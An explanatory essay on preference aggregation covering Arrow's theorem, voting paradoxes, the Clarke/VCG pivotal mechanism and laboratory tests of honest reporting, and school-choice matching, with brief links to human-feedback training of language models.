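# Preference aggregation in mechanism design and in AI alignment: the assumptions and their critics

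## What is assumed when people's preferences are collected and combined

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Electorates do this when they vote. Governments do it when they ask whether residents want a bridge enough to pay for it, and school districts do it when they assign places from families' ranked lists. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, do it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they have people compare pairs of responses and train the model towards the preferred ones.

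Social choice theorists study which procedures for combining preferences have acceptable properties. Their field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, starts from the fact that people know their own preferences and the organiser does not, so some may gain by misreporting them. Both theories make particular assumptions about what a preference is, and much of the debate about aggregation is over whether those assumptions hold for real people.

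### Preferences, choices and utilities

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), built it from a single relation, "at least as good as", which he required to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

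Arrow's account demands a lot of people, who must compare every possible pair of options before learning which ones will be available. Ten options require 45 comparisons, and a thousand require almost half a million. In welfare economics, the options are whole states of society, which Arrow describes as including everything from each person's goods and hours of work to municipal services, diplomacy and the erection of statues to famous men.

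Nobody can observe a person's preference ordering directly. A stated preference is one that a person reports, by vote, ranked list, survey answer or comparison. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person chooses. If someone always chooses in line with a complete and transitive ordering, an observer can reconstruct the whole ordering from their choices between pairs of options. Real behaviour is a less reliable guide to what people prefer. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a user eating Doritos whenever they are available. A system trained on that record will infer that the user prefers Doritos, although the user may want healthier food and be giving in to temptation. The chapter also cites doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire.

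A utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an option. Utilities are ordinal if only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences over three options. They are cardinal if the relative sizes of the differences between them also matter. Temperature is cardinal in this sense. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, but a rise of twenty degrees is twice a rise of ten on either scale.

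Even cardinal utilities do not justify an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from an option than another loses. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 if the town builds a road and 0 if it does not, while Bob's is 0 with the road and 6 without. Total utility is then 10 with the road and 6 without. Doubling Bob's numbers changes neither what he would choose nor how his own gains compare with his own losses, but total utility is now higher without the road, at 12 to 10. Adding utilities makes sense only if something fixes a common unit, and Arrow held that nothing does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that he took this view from the neoclassical economics of his time.

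### Majority voting and the Borda count

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. The case for majority rule is strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters shift toward an option.

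The trouble starts with a third option. Take three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Voter 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. An option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two is called a Condorcet winner, and here there is none. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins, but if B faces C first and the winner faces A, A wins. Arrow thought the US Congress of his day showed this pattern when choosing between no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public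 and parochial schools.

How often cycles occur depends on how much voters' rankings have in common. If all combinations of rankings were equally likely, large electorates would probably produce cycles, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

Borda proposed a different rule, the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The rule always produces a ranking, though sometimes with ties. It can also pick a winner when a majority prefers another option. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins with seven points to A's six, although three of the five people prefer A to B.

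| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, which makes A the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6. A supporter of A can say that most people want A, while a supporter of B can answer that nobody ranks B last and two of the five voters rank A last. The ballots do not settle the argument because they don't show how strongly those two voters object to A.

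B's win also depends on C, an option with no chance of winning. Without C, A wins by 3 votes to 2. If C stays but the two voters move A above C, A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Three voting rules can pick three different winners from the same rankings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B and two C > B > A. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then compares the rest, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest victory in a majority cycle (here A over B, by 12 to 11), puts B first.

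### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda argued over particular rules. Arrow instead wrote down properties that any acceptable rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives these conditions in their now-standard form.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual preference orderings.
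- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers.

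The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options and a finite number of people greater than one. Pairwise majority voting fails only the social ordering condition, and the Borda count fails only independence.

Arrow's 1950 proof for two people and three options shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that neither person's ranking has ties, and that the first person gets their way whenever the two disagree about x and y. Suppose also that the first person ranks x over y over z, and the second ranks y over z over x. The collective ranking puts x above y because the first person prefers x, and y above z because both people prefer y. By transitivity, it must put x above z. Only the first person prefers x to z, and under independence the collective ranking of x and z can depend only on how each person ranks those two options. The first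 person therefore prevails whenever the two disagree this way about x and z. Repeating the step with other rankings shows that the first person prevails in every disagreement about every pair, which makes them a dictator. The same reasoning applies if the second person is the one who gets their way about x and y.

So if neither person is to be a dictator, every disagreement must end in a tie. Suppose the first person ranks x over y over z, and the second ranks z over x over y. Both prefer x to y, so x ranks above y. They disagree about y and z, so those tie, which puts x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so those must tie too, and no ranking can both put x above z and tie them.

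Winning on one pair of options leads to winning on the others because the rule can use so little information. It can't use the strength of people's preferences, since rankings do not record it, or where people rank third options as a substitute. Arrow himself concluded that if interpersonal comparisons of utility are excluded, the only satisfactory methods that work for a wide range of preferences are dictatorial or "imposed", meaning that they fix some collective preferences regardless of what people want.

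Most of the controversy concerns independence. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. Critics replied that a death changes which options are available but not what voters prefer, whereas the condition concerns changes in preferences. Gerry Mackie objected that the condition also excludes information about relevant options. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean has defended the condition, arguing that voting rules without it are highly vulnerable to manipulation.

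The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information to judge social welfare. Sen's reading seems better, because the proof depends on that information being missing.

There are several standard ways around the impossibility. One is to restrict the preferences that voters can have. Suppose the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less as they move away from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. Another way is to use cardinal information, meaning how strongly people prefer one option to another. This helps only if those strengths can be compared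 between people, since Sen proved that the impossibility otherwise remains. John Harsanyi's theorem, an argument for ranking options by a weighted sum of utilities, takes this approach. A rule can also use a lottery to give several options a chance instead of naming one. Conitzer and colleagues raise this possibility for language models, which already produce their responses partly at random. Finally, voters can grade options from excellent to terrible. With an odd number of voters, ranking the options by their median grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions, but this helps only if "good" means much the same to everyone.

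### Private information and incentives

The theory up to this point takes people's rankings as given. The textbook chapter *Gibbard Satterthwaite* notes that this tacitly assumes people report them sincerely.

In the five-voter example, suppose one of the two who favour B really ranks B first, A second and C third. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie with 7 points each. But if this voter ranks A below C instead, A loses a point and B wins outright. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people. His medieval forerunners Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa had recommended oaths.

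Mechanism designers try to give people an incentive to report their preferences honestly. They specify which outcome should follow from each possible combination of true preferences, then look for a mechanism that will produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules for collecting people's reports and using them to determine an outcome and sometimes payments. The designer commits to the rules, and people who know their own preferences then decide what to report. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A weaker standard requires only that honest reporting be best for each person on average, given what they believe about the others and provided the others are honest too.

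Under the revelation principle, any outcome people reach by behaving strategically under one mechanism can also be reached under another where they report their preferences honestly, which keeps the search for a mechanism manageable. The designer works out how each person would have behaved under the original rules, given their preferences, and builds that behaviour into the new mechanism's rules. People then need only tell the truth, because the new rules carry out the strategy they would have chosen.

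The principle does not guarantee that a desirable outcome can be achieved, and the prospects are poor when people report only rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are three or more possible winners and people may have any preferences, the only strategy-proof rule that always chooses a single winner is a dictatorship. Much of mechanism design consists of ways around that result, such as payments or restrictions on preferences.

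Some social choice theorists think the danger of manipulation is overstated, because manipulating an election takes detailed knowledge of other people's ballots and, under some rules, a very hard computation. A separate limit of mechanism design is that good incentives can give people a reason to report their preferences only if they have already formed them.

### Six assumptions

The theory, and the practical schemes that draw on it, rest on some or all of the following assumptions.

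1. Settled preferences: people have preferences before anyone asks, which excludes preferences that they make up on the spot or that the question itself creates.
2. Ordered preferences: each person can rank all the options consistently, which excludes cycles and pairs that a person cannot compare.
3. Truthful reports: people report the preferences they have, which excludes strategic, careless and malicious answers.
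4. Comparability between people: one person's gain can outweigh another's loss on a common scale, which excludes Arrow's view that no such scale exists.
5. Sufficiency of preferences: a collective decision needs no information beyond preferences, whatever their content or origin, which excludes any independent weight for rights, needs, equality or the way a preference arose.
6. A fixed set of voters and options: it is clear from the start who counts and what they are choosing between, which excludes newcomers, future people and options that turn up along the way.

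Few methods need all six. Arrow's framework does without comparability, and utilitarian methods that add up utilities depend on it.

There is old evidence that people's preferences are not always ordered. When experimenters asked individuals to compare options two at a time, the answers often formed cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. May suggested in 1954 that these cycles can arise in the same way as Condorcet's cycles in majority voting. Someone who judges options on three criteria, and prefers whichever option is better on most of them, can form a cycle just as three voters can. If he was right, the inconsistency need not come from carelessness, and asking people to think harder would not necessarily remove it.

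An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what the sufficiency of preferences implies. Peter is very rich, Paul is desperately poor, and a proposed transfer would move some money from Peter to Paul. Paul favors it and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favor the transfer and Peter would still oppose it. If only preference orderings may count, the two transfers must get the same verdict. This follows from neutrality, which requires a rule to decide any two pairs of options the same way if they have the same pattern of preferences. Neutrality is stronger than Arrow's independence condition, which allows a rule to treat different pairs differently.

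Arrow was uneasy about counting every preference. He wrote that people feel preferences about what is none of their business should be irrelevant. But he saw no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa, and he concluded that deciding which preferences count is a value judgement.

The last assumption is that the voters and the options are already given. A theorist can stipulate both, and in an election the law supplies them, but for a language model someone has to choose them. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the options could be the handful of responses an evaluator sees, all possible responses to a prompt, probability distributions over responses, or even all possible settings of the model's parameters, though nobody could form preferences over parameter settings. The voters could be everyone the system affects,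 but in practice developers have mostly recruited them through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

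## The Clarke tax for deciding on a public good

Suppose three neighbours on a private road are deciding whether to put up street lights at a cost of 300. Street lights are a public good, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Only the neighbours know what the lights are worth to them. If each pays in proportion to the value they report, each has a reason to report too little and leave the bill to the others. If each pays a fixed 100, both those who want the lights and those who oppose them have a reason to exaggerate.

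In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that removes both temptations. William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961, and Theodore Groves described a wider family of such payments in 1973. Economists call the general scheme the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and they call Clarke's version for a yes-or-no project the pivotal mechanism.

### What rankings cannot do

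The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why designers turned to money. When at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof rule that picks a single winner without using chance is a dictatorship.

Under a strategy-proof rule, if x wins and one voter then changes their ranking without moving anything from below x to above it, x must still win. Much of the proof rests on this. Suppose y won instead. If the new ranking puts x above y, a voter who really held it would do better by submitting the old one. If the new ranking puts y above x, then so did the old one, and a voter who really held the old one would do better by submitting the new one. Either way a voter could gain by lying, which a strategy-proof rule rules out. Such a rule therefore responds to rankings in much the same restricted way as the rules in Arrow's theorem, and one person's power over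 one pair of options extends to other pairs, as it did there.

The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof. So is letting one randomly drawn ballot decide, because the voter whose ballot is drawn gets what they asked for and nobody else has any influence. Changing the form of the ballot does not help, since Gibbard's version of the theorem covers every kind of ballot. Under approval voting, for example, people mark every candidate they find acceptable. A voter who prefers A to B to C should approve only A if the race is between A and B, but both A and B if it is between B and C, so no single ballot is best in both cases.

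According to the revelation principle, honest reporting under suitable rules can reproduce any outcome of strategic behaviour. An example is a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each does best by bidding half their value if the other does the same. The auctioneer could instead ask both bidders for their values, give the item to whoever reports the higher one and charge the winner half the value they reported. Honest reporting is then each bidder's best response to an honest rival, and the result is the same. So if no mechanism with honest reports can achieve some goal, no mechanism can. The principle guarantees only that honesty is one possible pattern of behaviour under the new rules. There may be others, and these turned out to matter in laboratory experiments.

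### The payment formula

The neighbours could vote on the lights, and with only two options none of them would have a reason to lie. But suppose the lights cost 300, split equally among three neighbours who value them at 180, 90 and 60. Two of the three would pay 100 for something worth less than that to them, so they would vote no, even though the lights are worth 330 in total. A rule that takes account of these amounts has to give people a reason to state them truthfully.

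The VCG mechanism avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by restricting preferences. It assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that a person's utility is the value of the decision to them, in money, minus what they pay. An outcome is now a decision together with a list of payments, so there are far more than two outcomes, but the assumption rules out some rankings of them. For example, nobody prefers "lights, and I pay 50" to "lights, and I pay nothing".

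The mechanism asks everyone for the value they put on each option and picks the option x* with the highest total. Write Wᵢ(x) for the total value that everyone except person i reports for option x. Person i then pays

tᵢ = hᵢ − Wᵢ(x*),

where hᵢ can be any amount that does not depend on i's own report. Clarke set hᵢ to the highest total the others could have had if i had not taken part, which makes the payment equal to the loss that i's report imposes on them.

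Honesty is what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that i cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report. If i really values option x at vᵢ(x), i's utility is vᵢ(x*) + Wᵢ(x*) − hᵢ. Since i cannot change hᵢ, i wants the sum of the first two terms to be as large as possible. The mechanism picks the option that maximises i's *reported* value plus Wᵢ. If i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises the sum that i cares about, so a false report cannot make this sum larger.

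For the street lights it is easiest to subtract each neighbour's 100 share of the cost first.

| Neighbour | Value of lights | Net value | Net total of the others | Tax | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | +80 | −50 | 50 | +30 |
| Second | 90 | −10 | +40 | 0 | −10 |
| Third | 60 | −40 | +70 | 0 | −40 |

The net values add up to +30, so the lights go up. The first neighbour is pivotal, meaning the decision would have gone the other way without her. The other two lose 50 between them because of her, so she pays a tax of 50 on top of her share. Exaggerating would not change the tax, since it depends only on what the others report. If she understated her net value enough to stop the project, she would save the 50 in tax but lose a gain of 80.

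The third neighbour could stop the project by reporting a net loss of more than 70. He would then be pivotal and would have to pay a tax of 70, the amount the other two would lose. If he reports honestly, the lights go ahead and he loses only 40, so lying would leave him worse off. He also has no reason to understate his loss, because he pays no tax as long as the lights go ahead, however strongly he objects.

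### Money, waste and collusion

Adding the values to get 30 assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If the first neighbour is rich, 80 may be the price of a dinner to her, while 40 is a week's groceries to the third. The mechanism still approves the lights. Arrow saw no common unit for comparing one person's gains with another's losses. The mechanism stipulates that dollars are that unit, as economists also do when they obtain money values by survey. A designer can give a poor person's dollars more weight. If the third neighbour's loss counts three times, the total falls to −50 and the mechanism rejects the lights. Honest reporting is still each neighbour's best strategy if the payments are suitably adjusted and the weights do not depend on the reports. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the reported values do not indicate what they should be.

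Quasilinear utility also requires that people care only about the decision and their own payment, and that how much they value the lights does not depend on how much money they have left. This is a reasonable approximation for small sums, but a poor one for a project that could ruin someone financially.

The tax revenue is a separate difficulty. The lights bring the neighbours a net benefit of 30, but the tax takes 50, so unless the money is returned, they end up 20 worse off as a group than with no lights and no tax. Returning it gives them a reason to misreport. If they share the 50 equally, the third neighbour can gain by reporting −60 instead of −40. The lights still go ahead, but the first neighbour's tax rises to 70 and the third neighbour's refund rises from about 17 to about 23. Giving the money to strangers would preserve the incentive to report honestly, but the neighbours would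 still be worse off. A different formula would not solve the problem, because Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that every strategy-proof mechanism that always picks the option with the highest total is equivalent to one of Groves's. They later designed a scheme that, according to Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, comes very close to full efficiency without reaching it.

The third neighbour might also prefer to stay away, since taking part leaves him 40 worse off. Mechanism designers usually assume that everyone must take part. Saijo and Takehiko Yamato proved in 1999 that when nobody can be kept from using a public good, no mechanism can get everyone to take part voluntarily.

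The argument for honesty covers only one person lying alone, and two people can do better by lying together. Suppose the second and third neighbours both report −100. The total is −120, so the project fails. For each of them, the other two reports already add up to −20, so neither is pivotal and neither pays the tax. Together they avoid a loss of 50 without paying anything, while the first neighbour loses a gain of 80. Green and Laffont later proved that no Groves mechanism can prevent this, even if only a single coalition can form.

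Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, tested how easily people find such schemes. They divided 80 people at the University of Innsbruck into groups of five, each with a majority of three and a minority of two. Each group decided on four projects in each of ten rounds, and everyone knew everyone else's values.

| Project | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Group total |
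|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | +30 | +10 | +110 |
| Beta | −20 | +40 | +20 |
| Gamma | −30 | −20 | −130 |
| Delta | +10 | −40 | −50 |

Honest reports would have produced Alpha and Beta. The three could gain by each reporting −60 for Beta and +60 for Delta, the most extreme reports allowed. They would then get Alpha and Delta whatever the other two did, and pay no tax. Groups that could not communicate reached that result in only 27.5 per cent of rounds, and it did not become more common with practice. When members of each faction could chat for five minutes, it rose from 63 per cent of the first three rounds to 92 per cent of the last three.

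Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock had replied to this objection in 1977 that markets and majority voting are vulnerable to collusion too. That is fair, but Alpha and Delta are exactly the projects that would pass if the five voted on each one, so a few minutes of chat were enough to remove the mechanism's advantage over an ordinary vote. A better defence is that people often fail to manipulate when they could. Gantner and colleagues cite a Borda count experiment by Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe in which few people manipulated even when they knew the other voter's preferences. Manipulation became common only when they could also see the other voter's actual vote.

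### Do people report honestly in the laboratory?

Experimenters can test honesty directly because they decide what the project is worth to each participant and pay them accordingly. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether people would know what a real street light is worth to them.

Early experimental results for the Clarke tax were bad. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the rules to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value. About one report in ten was truthful, and 13 of 20 subjects never reported their true value. Reports did not become more honest with experience. The experimenters concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration, though they could not say why it had failed.

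Mori and Kawagoe (2001) proposed that people misreport because, although honesty is never worse than a lie under the pivotal mechanism, in any particular situation some lie does just as well. The second neighbour on the private road can report −10, −39 or +500, and in each case the lights go up and he ends up 10 worse off, so he could not learn from experience that −10 was the right answer. When Mori and Kawagoe gave subjects detailed tables of what they would earn under each combination of reports, the share of truthful reports rose from 16 to 47 per cent. Subjects who instead experienced many different values also came closer to the truth. So confusion accounts for much of the misreporting, but even with the tables more than half the reports were false.

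Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) think the mechanism is partly to blame. Many strategy-proof mechanisms have several equilibria, sets of reports in which nobody can gain by changing their own, and some of these lead to the wrong decision. The two neighbours who each report −100 are in such an equilibrium. If either switched to the truth, the project would still fail and nothing would change for them, so they could end up there without conspiring. Saijo and his colleagues call a mechanism secure if it is strategy-proof and every equilibrium gives the right outcome. In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Timothy Cason and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with a secure one, giving pairs of subjects earnings tables for each mechanism. Both members of a pair played the honest strategy about half the time under the pivotal mechanism and 81 per cent of the time under the secure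 one. This is encouraging, but hardly any mechanisms are secure. The one in the experiment belongs to the Groves family and requires that the options lie along a scale and that each person like an option less the further it is from their favourite point.

False reports do not always lead to bad decisions. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) reports an experiment in which groups of five repeatedly chose how much of a public good to provide under five different mechanisms. Subjects knew only their own preferences. Under the VCG mechanism, half of all decisions were exactly truthful, and the rest clustered around false reports that earned the subject just as much. VCG produced the most efficient results of the five mechanisms. Healy found that subjects mostly behaved as if they were responding to the average of what others had done in the last few rounds. People who behave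 this way may settle on a harmless false report and keep making it.

Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, compared the Clarke tax, also called the pivotal mechanism, with a scheme in which each person offers an amount. If the offers cover the cost, the project goes ahead, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Pairs of students in Tokyo decided on a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other. The students knew both values and received earnings tables instead of the rules. Forty students used each scheme for 20 rounds. Under the Clarke tax, both members of a pair reported their true value, or the neighbouring whole number that earned them the same, in 61 per cent of cases. The project was worth more than it cost, and it went ahead in at least 93 per cent of cases under the Clarke tax, compared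 with 79 per cent under voluntary contributions.

Although the Clarke tax did better at producing the right decision, the students earned more under the contribution scheme. The project's net benefit was only 2. With honest reports, the tax took half of that, and the student who valued the project at 9 paid a share of 10 and ended up worse off than with no project.

That comparison favored the contribution scheme, because students who know each other's values can work out what to offer, and the Clarke tax is meant for cases where they don't. In an earlier version of the study, Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) also ran sessions in which each student knew only their own value. Students were about as honest under the pivotal mechanism as before, and the contribution scheme lost its advantage in overall earnings. The contribution scheme still left people worse off less often, and the pivotal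 mechanism still made the right decision more often.

The journal version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports further sessions in which students got an explanation of the rules instead of a table. Of the 20 who valued the project at 9, 12 settled on a dominant strategy, as did 15 of the 20 who valued it at 13. Far more did so than in the groups of five and ten that Attiyeh and his co-authors had studied, which suggests that people can understand the rules when they have only one other person to think about and know that person's value.

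Some of the remaining false reports may not have been mistakes. Three of the 20 students with the higher value tended to report so little that the project failed. This cost them 1 or 2 units, saved their partner from losing 1, and left both with the same amount. The experimenters suggest that these students disliked inequality, but caution that they did not design the experiment to test this. If so, the students were acting on a concern for the other person's outcome, which the mechanism leaves out because it assumes quasilinear utility.

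### Where the mechanism is used

Even a mechanism's organisers can be wrong about whether honesty is a participant's best strategy. When Google began selling advertising by auction, it invoked Nobel Prize-winning theory to assure bidders that they would not feel they had paid too much. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), the auction was not strategy-proof, and the claim was probably an honest mistake. Participants in auctions, school matching and job matching also have difficulty telling whether honesty is their best strategy.

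How the organiser presents the choice strongly affects whether people report their true values. In Vickrey's sealed-bid auction, the simplest case of VCG, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, yet laboratory subjects usually bid more. They bid much closer to their true values in an auction where the price rises and bidders only decide when to drop out, even though the best strategy is the same in both auctions.

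The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen made a more basic objection in 1977. He argued that governments provide public goods through a political process very different from asking people to reveal their preferences, and that almost no public good had ever been provided by asking them. Most mechanism designers rejected the criticism and continued their work. Saijo, who had worked on these mechanisms, came to agree with much of it. In Japan, he writes, officials draft a plan, hold hearings attended mostly by opponents, revise the plan and send it to a council whose members they have chosen. He thinks designers should study how such a process performs before proposing to replace it.

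Facebook uses the VCG mechanism to allocate ad space. Advertisers value that space mostly for the money it brings them, and they bid often enough to learn how the auction works. Both conditions help the mechanism work, but neither holds for three neighbours deciding once about street lights.

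## Assigning school places from ranked lists

Many school districts let families choose among public schools, and popular schools attract more applicants than they have places. Districts do not sell the places, so they cannot use a payment like Clarke's to encourage families to report their preferences truthfully. Instead, they ask each family for a ranked list of schools and assign places using the lists and a set of priorities. Children who have a sibling at a school or live within walking distance of it usually get priority there, and a lottery breaks ties.

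School choice uses priorities as well as preferences, so it does not assume that preferences are sufficient. It also does not need to compare how strongly different families want a place, because priority decides who gets the last one. It does assume that each family cares only about where its own child goes, which is not true of a family that mainly wants two friends to stay together. Because preferences are restricted in this way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out a strategy-proof procedure here.

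### Boston's old procedure and deferred acceptance

In *School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) analysed the procedure Boston had used since 1999, which assigns places in rounds and makes every admission final. In the first round, each school considers only the students who listed it first and admits them in priority order until it is full. In the second round, schools with places left consider the remaining students who listed them second, and so on down the lists.

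Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Students 1 and 2 rank A over B over C, and student 3 ranks B over A over C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and school B's is 2, 3, 1. If all three submit their true rankings, A admits student 1 and B admits student 3 in the first round. Student 2 has the highest priority at B, but B is full by the time it considers her, so she gets C. If she had listed B first, B would have admitted her.

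In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described an alternative called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding. Places become final only when there are no more rejections.

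In the example, A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which takes her and rejects student 3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1, so student 3 ends up at C.

| Procedure | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure, all honest | A | C | B |
| Old procedure, student 2 lists B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | A | B | C |

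Student 2 loses nothing by trying A first, because applying to B later doesn't lower her priority there. In general, deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students. It also prevents what Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call justified envy, which arises when a student prefers another school to her own and that school has admitted someone with lower priority there.

Preventing justified envy can leave students with places they would rather swap. Suppose now that student 1 ranks B over A over C, while students 2 and 3 both rank A over B over C. School A's priority order is 1, 3, 2, and school B's is 2, 1, 3. Deferred acceptance assigns student 1 to A, student 2 to B and student 3 to C, although students 1 and 2 each prefer the other's school. If they swapped, student 3 would still be at C, but he would have justified envy of student 2, because he prefers A to C and has priority over student 2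 at A.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed a second strategy-proof mechanism, top trading cycles, that allows the swap. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority. Here student 1 points to B, B to student 2, student 2 to A, and A back to student 1. Every student in such a loop gets a place at the school they point to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and places. The choice between the two mechanisms depends on whether a priority is meant to be a claim that others must respect, as under deferred acceptance, or something students can trade, as under top trading cycles.

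### How Boston changed its rule

A *Boston Globe* article in 2003 drew on this analysis, and in October the school district invited the economists to a meeting. The district's guide had in effect been telling families not to be honest, suggesting that parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" should "consider choosing less popular schools". Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues report in *The Boston Public School Match* that about 80 per cent of families who applied in the first registration period got the school they listed first. This is weak evidence that families got what they wanted, since many may have followed the guide's advice.

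Some parents had worked out how to rank schools strategically. The West Zone Parent Group advised its members either to choose an undersubscribed school they liked as their first choice, or to list a popular school first and a less popular one second as a safe choice. Ranking a school second was always a mistake if it had more first-choice applicants than places, because it would fill up in the first round.

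This mistake is useful to researchers because they can spot it without knowing what a family really wants. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports it in 2,910 of 15,135 lists, or 19 per cent. Of the students who made it, 782 got no place at any school they had listed. Only 63 of those would have got one by leaving out the wasted second choice, though others might have done better with a different list.

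Families' unequal skill at strategizing became a central argument for reform. Pathak and Sönmez showed in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008) that under the old procedure, honest students in effect lose priority to strategic ones. But Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm found in *Playing on a Level Field* (2020) that in large markets where schools sort students into only a few priority groups, many honest students can prefer the old procedure and many strategic ones can prefer deferred acceptance, as well as the reverse.

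A task force recommended top trading cycles. The economists asked the Boston School Committee whether anyone would mind if two students traded priorities so that each could attend the school near the other's home. The city had reason to mind if it gave priority to nearby children because it valued their walking to school or feared lawsuits from families passed over. In July 2005 the committee voted for deferred acceptance.

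### Misreporting when honesty is best

Districts that use deferred acceptance often limit how many schools a family may list. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of the field, notes that this limit makes the mechanism no longer strategy-proof, because a student who lists only popular schools may get no place. Removing the limit does not make everyone report their preferences honestly. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) reports that Chilean college applicants tend to leave out programmes that are unlikely to admit them, even when they have room left on their lists. This is only mild evidence of a mistake, because leaving out such a programme does an applicant little harm.

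A centralised match for graduate psychology programmes in Israel offers a sharper test. Applicants ranked places with and without a scholarship in the same programme separately. The scholarships had no conditions, were prestigious and were worth up to $23,000 a year for master's students. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of these lists (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

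The organisers had told applicants in every email that a false list could only hurt them, and they kept the lists secret. A pop-up warned anyone who ranked only some of a programme's places. The true rate of misreporting may well be higher, since nobody can tell from a list whether an applicant really prefers the university ranked first.

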